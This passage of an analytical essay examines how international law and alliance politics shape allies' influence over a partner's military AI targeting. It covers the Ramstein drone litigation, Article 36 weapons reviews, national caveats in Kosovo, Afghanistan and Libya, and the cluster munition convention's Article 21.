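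Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, might close part of this gap. It commits states to respect the conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. *Closer to home*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that this creates two duties concerning other countries' forces. A state must not encourage or assist violations, and it must take active steps to bring the warring parties to respect the law. This duty is particularly strong towards a partner in a joint operation, because partners can influence each other. A government bound by it would find it hard to defend a decision not to ask about its partner's strikes.

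The United States doesn't accept such a broad reading. In 2016, the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that the country encourages others to comply with the law of war as a matter of policy, but that Common Article 1 doesn't legally require it to do so with every state and armed group. Even on the broad reading, an ally might satisfy the duty by raising concerns, offering training or asking for assurances. It would have to stop helping only if its help contributed to violations.

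Some legal reasons to refuse a partner are unrelated to how its weapons work. Under the rules on going to war, a state that lets another use its territory for an act of aggression commits aggression itself. A host that considers a war illegal therefore has a legal reason to close its runways altogether. Britain's reported decision in 2025 to withhold intelligence for US strikes on suspected drug boats also concerned the legality of the campaign.

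A few governments have written conditions on partnership into domestic law. The best known is the American Leahy Law, which bars assistance to a unit of a foreign country's security forces if there is credible information that the unit has committed even one gross violation of human rights. But *Closer to home* notes that the law is severely limited because the State and Defense Departments do not count harm to civilians during combat as a gross violation. A foreign unit could therefore keep its American assistance after a series of careless strikes. If allies copied this approach, they would seldom refuse assistance because of a poorly constrained targeting system.

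### Why one strike can be lawful for only one ally

Under Article 16, an ally is not responsible for helping with an act that only the ally has promised not to commit. This matters because the United States has stayed out of several treaties that bind most of its partners. The most important is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains most of the treaty rules on how to conduct attacks in wars between states. Turkey is the only other NATO member that has not joined it, according to *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024), a paper from Articles of War, a legal forum at the West Point military academy.

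The United States accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law, but it interprets some of them more loosely. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. All states agree that this covers tanks and the factories that make them. The United States adds "war-sustaining" objects, without which the enemy could not keep the war going, such as the assets Islamic State used to sell oil and the Taliban's income from drugs. The mainstream view is that selling oil is too remote from the fighting. If an American pilot and a European pilot each bomb the same kind of oil tanker, Washington may consider its pilot's strike lawful while the European government considers its own pilot's strike unlawful.

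Whether the European state may help with the American attack depends on why the two states' positions differ. A state that has joined the treaty against cluster bombs doesn't breach Article 16 by helping a state that hasn't joined to use them, although a treaty can contain its own rule on assistance. The oil tanker is a harder case, because both states accept the same definition but disagree about what it means. If a court later decided that the American reading was wrong, the attack would have been unlawful for both states, and the European state could not defend its help by saying that its own obligations were stricter.

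An ally that bans a kind of AI weapon for itself would therefore face little added liability for helping others use it. Suppose Germany joined a treaty against autonomous weapons that attack people and the United States did not. Article 16 would not stop Germany from hosting the American weapons for otherwise lawful attacks, unless the treaty also prohibited assistance.

Disagreements between allies over whom they may attack cause particular problems for software that compiles lists of targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that forces may attack a member of an armed group at any time only if that member has a continuous combat function. Denmark applies the same rule in its military manual. The United States considers membership of a hostile armed group sufficient. A program trained on American labels might therefore list a group's cook as a target, and a Danish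 pilot who relied on that list could break Danish rules even though the program had identified the cook correctly.

### The Ramstein ruling

A similar disagreement decided a long German case about American drones. On 29 August 2012, a US drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed a Muslim cleric, a police officer and three suspected members of al-Qaeda. A pilot in the United States cannot have a direct radio link to Yemen because of the Earth's curvature. DW's *US drone war* (2025) explains that the pilot's commands travel by fibre-optic cable to the American air base at Ramstein, in western Germany, which relays them onwards. In 2010 and 2011, the Americans had told the German defence ministry about the planned satellite relay station, and the ministry had replied that it had no objections.

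Relatives of the dead sued the German government in 2014 and lost in the first court. In 2019, a higher court in Münster partly agreed with them and ordered the government to ensure that American use of Ramstein for strikes in Yemen complied with international law. Its 139-page judgment examined American drone warfare in detail and found reasons to doubt that past strikes had been lawful, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ruling in 2020, and the relatives took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

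The Constitutional Court dismissed their complaint in July 2025, but it set a test that could apply to other partners and other weapons. Germany, it held, has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, including for foreigners abroad. Individuals can't enforce this mandate, as Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, explain. It becomes a concrete duty that they can enforce only under two conditions:

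1. The danger has a sufficient connection to German state authority, meaning that German state bodies made a specific contribution of some weight.
2. There is a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate rules of humanitarian law or human rights that protect life.

To meet the second condition, the complainants need weighty indications that make systematic violations a serious fear and not just a possibility. They don't have to prove that such violations have already happened. Past violations, decisions of international courts and reports by human rights organisations can all count as evidence, but isolated violations are not enough.

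The relay station met the first condition or came close to it. It was built specifically for the drones, and the German government knew about it. Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a case note for law students, quotes the court as saying that these circumstances appear capable of giving Germany a special responsibility. The note treats the condition as met, and so do Frau and Brunner. But *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*, a news report from osna.fm, says that the court left the question open.

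The complaint failed on the second condition. The judges found the American view of membership in armed groups tenable, without deciding whether it or the ICRC's narrower view was right. They also gave weight to the German government's opinion on whether the American view was tenable, as a court must when that opinion is itself tenable. Because the court deferred to both governments, evidence that most lawyers disagree with the United States would not have been enough for the relatives to win.

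Alliance membership worked against the complainants too. Alpmann Schmidt notes that the German constitution protects the country's ability to act in foreign affairs and be a partner in alliances, and that courts must consider this when they define its duties to protect people abroad. The argument that allies reward constraint assumes that a host gains leverage when its guest depends on it. In the Ramstein case, Germany's wish to remain a good ally was a legal reason to expect less of it as host. Nils Schmid, a state secretary in the defence ministry, welcomed the ruling because it left Germany leeway to be a reliable ally.

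The relatives called the ruling "dangerous and disturbing", according to JURIST's *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base* (2025). Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, who represented them, thought it at least left future cases possible.

In February 2026, the court refused to hear the next case, a complaint by a Palestinian man about German gearboxes for Israeli tanks. The court relied partly on Israel's assurances that it would comply with humanitarian law and on changes to German export policy, and left open whether Germany had a concrete duty to protect him. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Illusion of Compliance* (2026) objects that victims can't produce the evidence the court wants without confidential information from the Israeli military. Anyone challenging help for a secret targeting program would face the same difficulty.

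### What an ally would have to know about a targeting model

No court seems to have ruled yet on an ally that supplied data for a partner's military AI, so the existing rules apply only by analogy. Suppose an ally gives its partner thousands of labelled satellite images, which the partner uses to train a program that finds missile launchers. The program later mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher, and the partner's missile kills the driver.

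The images must first have contributed significantly to the strike. This would be hard to prove if they were a small part of a huge training set, and much easier if they were the only pictures of that type of launcher. German courts have treated equipment similarly. The Ramstein relay had been built for drone operations, whereas a court in Hesse called the licences for tank gearboxes "normatively neutral" because the government had no influence over how Israel used the tanks. A data set prepared for a targeting program resembles the relay, while an archive of images that the partner also uses to make maps and assess weather damage is closer to the gearboxes.

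Knowing that the program makes mistakes isn't enough to make the ally liable, because an attacker can take proper care, make an honest mistake and break no law. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are wrong. If analysts check every alert against other intelligence, they may catch most of the errors, and the ally has little reason to expect unlawful attacks. If officers fire on the alert alone, in an area full of lorries, the ally has much more reason to expect them. To be liable under the knowledge standard, the ally would probably have to know how the partner uses the alerts as well as how often they are wrong. Under the intention standard, it would also have to mean to help with unlawful attacks.

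The rules on when a state answers for its partner's strikes give the best legal support for the idea that allies will reward constraints. A real check by a person, or a rule against using the program near busy roads, makes unlawful strikes less likely and gives the ally's lawyers a safeguard to cite. But the lawyers need only enough reassurance to conclude that they know of no violations, which is much less than proof that the check works.

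AI might make the second part of the Ramstein test easier to satisfy. Different officers make different mistakes, which a court could treat as isolated cases. A program that mistakes fuel lorries for launchers will probably repeat the error wherever it runs until someone fixes it. If the partner knows about the error and keeps using the program, the resulting strikes begin to look systematic. This argument doesn't extend to a program that faithfully applies the American view of who is a lawful target, because the German court has already accepted that view as tenable.

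Not knowing how a partner's program works can protect an ally that only supplies data from legal responsibility. The ally can't know about a flaw in code it has never seen, and it may prefer not to see the test results. If the results showed that the program flags ambulances and the ally kept sending images, it would find it much harder to plead ignorance. The law can therefore give allies a reason not to inspect a partner's systems, which is a serious problem for the argument because it depends on those inspections.

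The protection is unlikely to last, though. Reports of civilian deaths can give an ally knowledge of the harm even if it has no access to the code. On the broad reading of Common Article 1, the ally should be using its influence to get its partner to respect the Geneva Conventions regardless of what it knows.

When an ally's own forces carry out the strike, an opaque targeting program only adds to the ally's legal risk. Its pilots and commanders must do what they reasonably can to verify the target, which is harder when they can't see the basis for the program's output. The Hawija commission faulted the Netherlands for what it could and should have known, so a similar inquiry would probably not accept the secrecy of a partner's software as an excuse. An ally therefore has more legal reason to demand access to a targeting program when it contributes jets than when it shares archived satellite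 images.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The duty covers imports, so when Norway buys an American drone, it must reach its own conclusion, even if American lawyers have already approved the design.

Fewer than half of NATO's members carry out formal Article 36 reviews, according to *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), published by Articles of War in 2025. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway are among those that do. The United States has no treaty obligation to review new weapons but has done so as a matter of policy since 1974. In the 1990s, the Army cancelled an anti-personnel laser after reviewers concluded that it would cause unnecessary suffering. More recently, reviewers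 reportedly restricted a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target, to open battlefields until its sensors could better distinguish lawful targets from protected people. Allies might want exactly this kind of constraint, and the United States imposed it through its own procedure.

Articles of War uses Fury, an uncrewed jet that the American company Anduril was developing for the US Air Force, to show what an allied review would involve. Fury's software classifies threats and can propose attacks while a person supervises. An update could reduce that person's role, and the ICRC reads Article 36 as requiring a new review after such a significant change. The reviewers would need to examine the training data, the model's weights and how a person can override it. But Anduril treats its weights and autonomy software as trade secrets, and American export rules keep critical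 code in encrypted modules.

If a buyer's lawyers can't examine the software, the buyer has a legal reason to reject it, which gives the seller a commercial reason to let them inspect it or to add settings for different national rules. The buyer and seller may want different settings. American policy allows a drone to attack unless its supervisor vetoes the strike within a set time, while British doctrine calls for a person to actively confirm an autonomous strike on an urgent target. Articles of War suggests that export licences could include the disclosures reviewers need, and that NATO could set up a joint review team.

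Article 36 gives allies much less influence over weapons they don't buy. If American crews flew Fury from a Norwegian runway, Norway would not be acquiring or adopting the drone, so it would have no clear duty to review it. Its liability for hosting the flights would again depend on Article 16 and what it knew. It is also unsettled whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or a means or method of warfare, so a state might use a partner's decision-support program without any formal review.

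## What national caveats did in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya

An ally has little legal say over weapons it doesn't buy, but it can always limit what its own forces do. Governments placed such limits, called caveats, on their troops long before military AI was a concern, so past wars offer some evidence of how far one partner's limits restrain another.

A caveat limits the forces of the state that made it. It may also limit the joint operation, if no other state will do the job, and it may change what a stronger partner does with its own forces. Suppose Norway forbids its pilots to attack targets that only software has identified. If American jets attack those targets instead, the rule has limited only Norway. If no other jets are available, the targets are not attacked and the rule has also limited the operation. The constraint has spread to the Americans only if they start having people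 check such targets before their own jets attack them.

### Kosovo: allies who vetoed targets

In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. The alliance expected about two days of strikes, but the campaign lasted 78 days. According to RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, the United States provided 700 of the 1,055 aircraft and more than 90% of the refuelling planes. It still needed the other 18 members to agree to the war, and some of them to open their bases and airspace.

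Those governments used their position to check fixed targets for political sensitivity and likely harm to civilians, according to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001). American doctrine leaves the choice of individual targets to the military commander, within political guidance. In this war, review of a proposed target could involve the American political leadership, the North Atlantic Council and individual allied governments, and it often added two weeks. Of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, 495 also needed higher approval, and more than 150 were still waiting when the war ended. Governments also changed their minds about targets they had approved, sometimes when the aircraft were already on their way.

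Partial approval could spoil a plan. Planners submitted several targets to stop production at an oil refinery, but they received permission for only some, and the refinery kept part of its capacity. Michael Short, the American general who commanded the air campaign, wanted to pressure Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, and his circle. But Short recalls in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin decided on fixed targets and left him only the mobile ones, such as tanks. According to the website *Allied unity*, the BBC reported in October 1999 that Short blamed France for vetoing a number of attacks.

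This is the best evidence in any of the three wars that allied limits can restrain the stronger partner. American commanders wanted to destroy some targets at once that American bombers attacked weeks later or not at all. But American politicians wanted some of the same limits. They reviewed targets too, and President Clinton ruled out a ground war from the start. The figures don't show how many of the 495 targets would have been approved quickly if Washington alone had made the decision.

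The restraint also weakened as the war went on. The commanding general later received authority to approve fixed targets if he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. The allies' limits changed what the United States did in the joint war, but apparently didn't change the US Air Force's view of how it should fight in future. Afterwards the Air Force revised its doctrine to make a better case for its own way of choosing targets and, GAO notes, told commanders in the drafts to be prepared to cope with political constraints.

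The United States also kept some missions in its own chain of command. It issued its own air tasking order, or schedule of missions, alongside NATO's and used it for stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* describes a dispute over Apache attack helicopters, whose American commander was willing to put them on the American schedule but not on NATO's. The Apaches never flew in combat during the campaign. Washington had good reason to keep the details of stealth flights secret, so the separate schedule doesn't prove that it was evading vetoes, but allies still couldn't object to missions they didn't know about.

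One refusal at the end of the Kosovo war did stop an American general's plan completely. Russian troops were moving to seize the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and Wesley Clark, NATO's top commander, ordered British troops to block the runways. The British general Mike Jackson refused, saying he would not start a third world war for Clark. Auerswald and Saideman's *NATO at War* (2014) recounts that Clark appealed to Jackson's superior in London and failed. Britain's red card, its right to refuse a NATO order, could stop the plan because the British were leading the advance.

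### Afghanistan: caveats that moved the work to others

NATO took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan in 2003. Its commanders had to work around between 50 and 80 known caveats, according to Saideman and Auerswald's *Comparing Caveats*, plus an unknown number that governments had never written down. The most obvious were geographic. Germany, for instance, kept its troops in the north unless the defence minister permitted an exception. Other contingents could fight only in self-defence, could not operate at night or in snow, or could not work with particular partners. Some governments forbade commanders to split a battalion into smaller units.

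A government could also require its officers to get permission from home before acting. According to Canadian officers, French trainers and the Afghan battalion they were advising arrived about 24 hours late after a prison break in 2008 because they were waiting for approval from Paris.

In 2006, a crowd attacked a small Norwegian base in Meymana, in north-west Afghanistan. The Norwegians called for help, but caveats kept nearby forces, chiefly the Germans, from leaving their areas. British troops moving into the far south eventually sent a relief force, and a senior American general called it "a near thing". German officials later said that NATO had never asked their troops to rescue an ally, and that the minister could have approved a rescue if asked. Officers from other countries disputed this.

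Caveats became a main subject of NATO's summit in Riga that November. Afterwards, NATO announced that about 26,000 of ISAF's 32,000 troops were "more useable", though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Out of Riga* gives the figure as 20,000. RFE/RL reported that every ally also promised to help others in an emergency, and that the ISAF commander alone would decide what counted as one. The allies' promises varied a lot. France would let its troops leave Kabul case by case. Spain would let its troops go to evacuate the wounded but not to fight, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US sees Afghanistan as test of NATO role*. In 2009, NATO's top commander, John Craddock, still complained that caveats "increase the risk to every service member".

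The countries with fewer caveats generally lost more soldiers. *NATO at War* rates caveats by whether troops could operate in the dangerous south and east and whether they could take part in offensives:

| Country | Caveats | Killed by end of 2009 | Troops in late 2009 | Deaths per 100 troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Medium, then loose | 138 | 2,830 | 4.9 |
| Denmark | Loose | 30 | 750 | 4.0 |
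| United States | Loose | 947 | 31,855 | 3.0 |
| United Kingdom | Loose | 245 | 9,000 | 2.7 |
| Spain | Tight | 22 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| Poland | Loose | 16 | 2,025 | 0.8 |
| Italy | Tight | 20 | 2,795 | 0.7 |
| Germany | Tight | 29 | 4,245 | 0.7 |
| Turkey | Tight | 2 | 820 | 0.2 |

The last column is rough, because it divides several years of deaths by the size of the force at one moment. Spain and Poland also break the pattern. The table shows why the Canadians felt they were carrying somebody else's share, and why officers began to call the most restricted contingents "ration-consumers". But it can't show that German caution caused Canadian deaths, because the Canadians might have gone to Kandahar anyway.

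None of these caveats seems to have made the United States more cautious. It continued Operation Enduring Freedom, its separate counter-terrorism mission, even though the German parliament largely kept German troops out of it. Saideman and Auerswald think that troop shortages and caveats eased the pressure on the insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its own force in 2009. European caveats therefore led the United States to fight more of the war itself.

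### Where caveats come from

Saideman and Auerswald interviewed about 85 officials and officers and concluded that national caveats depend mainly on how a country's government makes decisions. Those who argue that allies reward constraint assume instead that partners set limits because they distrust a system or the way somebody uses it.

In a coalition government, parties that dislike a mission can demand caveats in exchange for their votes, and the parties that support it have to accept them or the troops don't go. Changing the caveats later means renegotiating the deal, so they tend to last. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, can set few caveats or many and change them quickly.

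They compared the 16 countries with at least 500 troops in Afghanistan. Of the eight that they class as coalition governments, four had tight caveats, three had medium ones and only Denmark had loose ones. The other eight varied more. Britain, Poland and the United States had loose caveats, Australia had medium ones, Spain and Romania had tight ones, and Canada and France loosened theirs during the war. Turkey may not belong in the coalition group, because a single party had governed it since 2002. Without Turkey, six of the seven coalition governments still had tight or medium caveats.

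When one person decides how much freedom commanders get, Saideman and Auerswald explain the choice by that person's experience. Ray Henault, Canada's military chief until 2005, had seen the scandal after Canadian soldiers beat a Somali prisoner to death in 1993, and he gave commanders little discretion. His successor, Rick Hillier, had commanded ISAF, where he often could not get the Canadian colonel in charge of Canada's troops to let him use them. As chief, Hillier let commanders act first and explain afterwards.

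Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Public support for the mission averaged 18% in Turkey and 21% in Poland, yet Turkey's caveats were tight and Poland's loose. British voters were slightly less supportive than German ones, but British troops had far more freedom. Terrorist attacks at home don't predict caveats either, since Spain kept tight limits after the Madrid bombings of 2004. *NATO in Afghanistan*, the book Auerswald and Saideman developed from this work, draws on more than 250 interviews and again traces caveats to domestic politics.

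This finding is a problem for the argument. If Germany imposes a caveat to hold its government together, an American commander can't get it lifted by adding safeguards to an American weapon, unless those safeguards satisfy the party that demanded the caveat.

In Afghanistan, the alliance rewarded members for loosening their limits. President Nicolas Sarkozy wanted France to have more influence in NATO and, according to the French interviews, realised that this depended on doing more in Afghanistan. He moved a battalion from Kabul to a more dangerous province. Canada also seems to have had more influence over the war than Germany, which had more troops there.

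### The Kunduz air strike

In spring 2009, the insurgency grew around Kunduz, in the German sector. In April, the German defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, lifted some limits on offensive operations and heavy weapons. Members of the parliamentary defence committee apparently learned of this only in July.

On 4 September, a German colonel in Kunduz called for an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The tankers were stuck in a riverbed, and villagers had come to collect the fuel. The American pilots reportedly offered to fly low over the tankers first to scatter the crowd, but the colonel declined. The pilots then dropped their bombs. *NATO at War* puts the dead at more than a hundred civilians, though other counts are lower.

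Jung, by then the labour minister, resigned in November over his former ministry's handling of information about civilian deaths. German prosecutors closed their case against the colonel in 2010, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found no fault with their investigation. Saideman and Auerswald think the military probably went back to the stricter rules in practice, regardless of what the written rules allowed.

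Germany had some of the tightest caveats in Afghanistan, but they applied only to German troops. At Kunduz, they didn't stop a German officer from using American aircraft to do what German forces had no means of doing themselves. The American pilots had proposed something more cautious but relied on his judgement, much as Dutch pilots relied on American intelligence at Hawija. A government that bans autonomous weapons for its own forces could likewise end up asking a partner to use them on its soldiers' behalf in an emergency.

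### Libya: states that agreed but did not bomb

All 28 NATO members approved the air operation over Libya in 2011, but only eight attacked targets on the ground: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States. Dutch and Spanish jets patrolled the no-fly zone without bombing, and Turkish ships helped enforce the arms embargo. Many members sent nothing. Germany, which had abstained when the UN Security Council authorised the intervention, took its crews off NATO's surveillance planes in the Mediterranean, then offered crews to relieve its allies in Afghanistan.

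These choices had little effect on other states' rules. A Dutch pilot who could not bomb a tank left it to a Danish or British pilot. When British jets abandoned an attack because civilians were in the area, their own crews made the decision. In the one prominent change of position, Italy loosened its limits. It had lent its bases but kept its aircraft from bombing until late April, when it joined the strikes after appeals from its allies.

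In Libya, the United States handed most of the bombing to its allies in early April and concentrated on refuelling, surveillance and other support. It did this for its own political reasons, not because a partner's caveat required it. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, nevertheless complained in June that fewer than a third of NATO members had been willing to take part in strikes.

### Whether caveats are worth their cost

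Officers who have commanded coalitions mostly think that caveats do harm. During the Kosovo campaign, one unnamed general called it "Constant Drizzle", in contrast to Instant Thunder, an air plan from the Gulf War, according to the Hoover Institution. Some senior American officials told GAO that the war lasted two or three times as long as necessary, which they said increased the damage in Yugoslavia and the danger to pilots, who had to keep flying past working air defences. If they are right, limits that allies imposed largely to protect civilians may have led to some civilian deaths. But nobody tried the plan they were defending, and a heavy attack on central Belgrade might have killed many people and split the alliance.

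Without caveats, however, there might have been no operation. *NATO at War* argues that if members had to take part in everything they approved, they would vote against most missions. Some of GAO's witnesses doubted that the Kosovo campaign would have begun if every ally had known it would last almost three months.

Critics of caveats compare the coalition with the same coalition without limits, while defenders compare it with a smaller coalition or none. The defenders' comparison is fairer where the reluctant state would otherwise have stayed at home, which seems likely for Germany, whose parliament had to approve the deployment every year. It is less convincing where a government could have accepted the risk but preferred to leave it to others. In either case, the people who bear the risks of the compromise are rarely the ones who made it, and the Norwegians in Meymana, for example, had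 no part in the one made in Berlin.

Undeclared caveats do the most damage. A commander who knows that a battalion can't leave its province can station another one nearby. Several senior officers described undeclared caveats to Saideman and Auerswald, and more than one called them "insidious", because commanders discover them only when they need the troops.

### From soldiers to software

Domestic bargaining would probably shape limits on military AI much as it shaped limits on troops. If a small party in a German or Dutch governing coalition objects to autonomous weapons, its partners may accept a condition to keep the government together. Other allies would then have to plan around that condition, which may outlast the weapon that prompted it.

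The United States could also replace a reluctant ally more easily than it did in Afghanistan, where it had to send tens of thousands of its own soldiers to make up for missing European troops. If an ally's pilots refuse to attack targets chosen by software, a few more American drones may be enough to replace them. The ally would still control its vote in the North Atlantic Council and any of its runways that the drones needed.

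Vetoes on individual targets would be much harder to keep. The 778 fixed targets in Kosovo averaged about ten a day over 78 days, and even at that rate the reviewers fell behind. Governments never tried to review mobile targets one by one. A program that proposes hundreds of targets a day would push allies further towards limits agreed in advance.

Caveats on soldiers are also easier to apply than caveats on AI targeting, because everyone knows which soldiers are German. A target found by a program looks the same on a shared map as one found by an analyst. Unless the headquarters labels the target, an ally that forbids its pilots to act on a program's identification alone can't tell which missions to refuse.

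Software might enforce a caveat more reliably than people do. In 2003 and 2004, a Belgian colonel, Roger Housen, had to collect heavy weapons from Afghan factions in the Panjshir Valley, where Belgium did not allow its troops to go. The defence minister refused to make an exception. Housen took the troops anyway, knowing that Brussels would find out only if somebody died. A Belgian drone with the same boundary in its code would have turned back, or at least recorded who had changed the boundary.

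The complaint that caveats shift danger onto allies would also change with AI weapons. Many Afghan caveats kept a country's soldiers away from the fighting and left it to their allies. A state that refuses to use autonomous drones may instead have to send its own crews, putting its own people at risk. Its allies would have more reason to object if they shared a base with it and its officers had to approve every shot at an incoming missile.

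## Whose rules apply when allies differ

Allies who share a base have to decide whose rule governs a shot fired from it. The argument that allies reward constraints holds only if they all adopt the strictest member's rule instead of each following its own, because otherwise one cautious government's limit doesn't bind the others' weapons. In practice, coalitions have mostly stayed closer to separate national rules.

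### One strict rule for everyone

A single strict rule is attractive because it is simple. Every member follows the same instructions and, as Goddard explains, whatever the coalition does should in theory be lawful for all of them. But some members give up attacks they consider lawful, even when the cautious state would have had no responsibility for them. Two officers can also read the same text differently, and states would probably keep their red cards anyway.

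One approach is for every state in an operation to accept the full legal framework of the most constrained partner. The lawyer Marten Zwanenburg, writing in the International Review of the Red Cross' *Multinational operations and the law* (2013), calls this "maximalist" and knew of no operation in which it had happened. For the United States, this approach would mean following Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined, for the length of the operation. One likely obstacle is the fear that, if a state follows a rule as a matter of policy, others may claim it has accepted the rule as customary law. The United States could have the same worry about human approval of each attack. If it agreed to require approval to keep an ally in one operation, others might later cite that concession to argue that the law requires it everywhere.

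The nearest thing to an exception came from Afghanistan, where the strongest partner accepted a stricter rule. In December 2008, General McKiernan, the American commander of ISAF, ordered its troops to take measures to reduce civilian casualties. His successor, General McChrystal, updated the order in July 2009 with far-reaching limits on air strikes and artillery that went beyond what the law required. American troops in ISAF had to follow these limits too. But McChrystal imposed them because he thought the coalition would lose the war if civilian deaths turned Afghans against it, and Zwanenburg treats the greater uniformity between allies as a side effect.

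It can also be hard to say which rule is strictest. Suppose one ally lets its drones attack vehicles without approval but bans them from attacking people, while another lets its drones attack either if an officer approves each attack. The first rule is stricter about people and the second is stricter about vehicles. A coalition that adopted both limits would need approval for every attack on a vehicle and could never attack people with drones, which is stricter than either ally wanted.

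### Separate rules for each state

Under the opposite approach, which Zwanenburg calls "minimalist", the common plan is no stricter than the obligations of the least constrained member, and the other members add caveats. Governments can then approve plans that their own troops could not carry out. Germany at first did not consider itself a party to an armed conflict in Afghanistan, yet it agreed to ISAF rules of engagement that permitted acts lawful only in an armed conflict. Its caveats barred German soldiers from those acts.

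This approach makes the commander's job harder, because different parts of the force follow different rules. It also gives each government more to supervise. Goddard notes that a state must keep enough control over everything it may have to answer for, and that this gets harder as the partners' forces become more integrated.

An ally's stricter rules may make little difference to the people being targeted. Two American generals told a Senate committee that some Afghan drug traffickers were on a Pentagon target list because they gave money to the Taliban. At least some other NATO governments had a narrower view of who counts as taking a direct part in the fighting. ISAF's commander could therefore send some countries' troops after a trafficker but not others'. The narrower view protected the trafficker from the troops of the states that held it, but it didn't take anyone off the American list.

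### How coalitions combine the two

Most coalitions fall between these extremes. Commanders often keep a table, or matrix, of national positions, as the coalition in Iraq did. It might show that one contingent may fire to protect property, another may not, and a third has to ask its capital first. The commander then gives each job to a contingent that is allowed to do it.

Coalitions also make these differences matter less often, commonly by giving each country its own area, where its troops deal mostly with one another. This works less well for aircraft, which are too expensive and scarce to confine to one province, so a ground controller from one country often guides a pilot from another. If the pilot's country considers the target unlawful, that country may be responsible for the attack even though the pilot relied on a controller whose country had no objection. Red cards are meant to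 catch such cases before take-off.

Allies sometimes narrow the difference between their rules. Australia, which had joined Additional Protocol I, issued a declaration clarifying how it understood "military advantage" in the treaty. This helped Australia align its targeting with that of the United States without the United States having to join.

Goddard thinks common rules become more valuable as partners' forces become more integrated. Shared AI systems would integrate them a great deal, so allies may have good reason to want common rules. We can't infer from this whether they would choose the strictest ones. Weapons that some allies have banned and others have kept offer better evidence.

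### Cluster bombs and Article 21

A cluster munition is a container that scatters many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and can kill people years later. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans these weapons. The United States stayed out, but many of its allies wanted to join.

Article 1 of the convention forbids parties to assist anyone in using cluster munitions. Allies worried that an ordinary joint operation with American forces might break this rule, and the United States encouraged that worry. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) describes how the United States lobbied its allies privately while refusing to attend the negotiations. One State Department official warned that cooperation within NATO was "in the crosshairs" of the treaty. Another claimed that the draft would keep American warships out of disaster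 relief because most US units had cluster munitions in their inventory. That claim puzzled even officials from other NATO countries.

The allies' concern about joint operations was nevertheless real, and the negotiators settled it almost last. A Swiss ambassador led the talks on it with fewer than 20 delegations, whereas the talks on which weapons to ban were open to everyone. The final obstacle was American bases. France had none and Germany did not exercise jurisdiction over those on its soil, but Britain was legally responsible for those on its territory, including the one on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

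The result was Article 21. Under it, a party to the convention:

- must encourage other states to join, tell its partners about its own obligations, and make its best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions;
- may take part in military operations with states that might use them;
- still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use them itself, or expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition.

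Suppose a Dutch ground controller calls for an American air strike. If the controller alone chooses the weapon, the controller is prohibited from asking for cluster bombs. If the controller asks only for help against a column of vehicles and the pilot chooses the weapon, the wording of that prohibition doesn't cover the request.

States still disagree about how much help a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may give an ally that uses these weapons. The ICRC's *Interoperability and National Legislation* (2012) holds that parties may not transport the weapons, train others to use them or let a partner store them on their territory. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2024), a campaign group, adds that parties may not help plan cluster munition attacks or agree to rules of engagement that allow them. The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) counted at least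 17 states broadly agreeing that Article 21 does not permit deliberate assistance. Australia, Canada and Britain, three of the closest American allies, disagreed. Australia's defence department said that its personnel could provide planning, intelligence and logistics for an operation that might involve a cluster munition attack. Canada's chief negotiator resigned over his government's reading of the article.

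The United States read Article 21 more broadly still. In a diplomatic message to Afghanistan in December 2008, the State Department maintained that the article covered the transit, storage and even use of American cluster munitions on a party's territory. Germany seems to have tolerated something close to this. In 2024, a US Army spokesperson confirmed that the army had shipped cluster shells to Ukraine from its base at Miesau in western Germany, although German law forbids moving such weapons through the country. German officials said they could not confirm that the shells had been there.

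The British government regards the arrangement as a success. It told the House of Lords that its forces had fought alongside all their allies, whether or not those allies had joined the convention, according to Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*. This success weakens the argument that alliances reward constraint. The allies that joined had a strict rule backed by a treaty, and bases that the United States needed, but they used their influence on the treaty to make sure that the rule would not interrupt cooperation. They still have a duty to discourage a partner from using the weapons, which may carry some weight in private, but the partner can ignore them without losing access to their bases.

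A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar article before America's allies would join, but that article's ban on express requests would be easy to avoid. When an officer asks a shared network to stop a vehicle, the software chooses the weapon, so a state could benefit from an autonomous attack without having requested one.

### The return of landmines

The ban on anti-personnel mines is older, so allies have had more time to influence the United States. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa. It also forbids assistance, but it has no equivalent of Article 21. Human Rights Watch argued during the cluster munition talks that no such article was needed, because members of the mine ban had used national laws and declarations to clarify what "assist" meant and had found practical ways to operate with allies outside the treaty.

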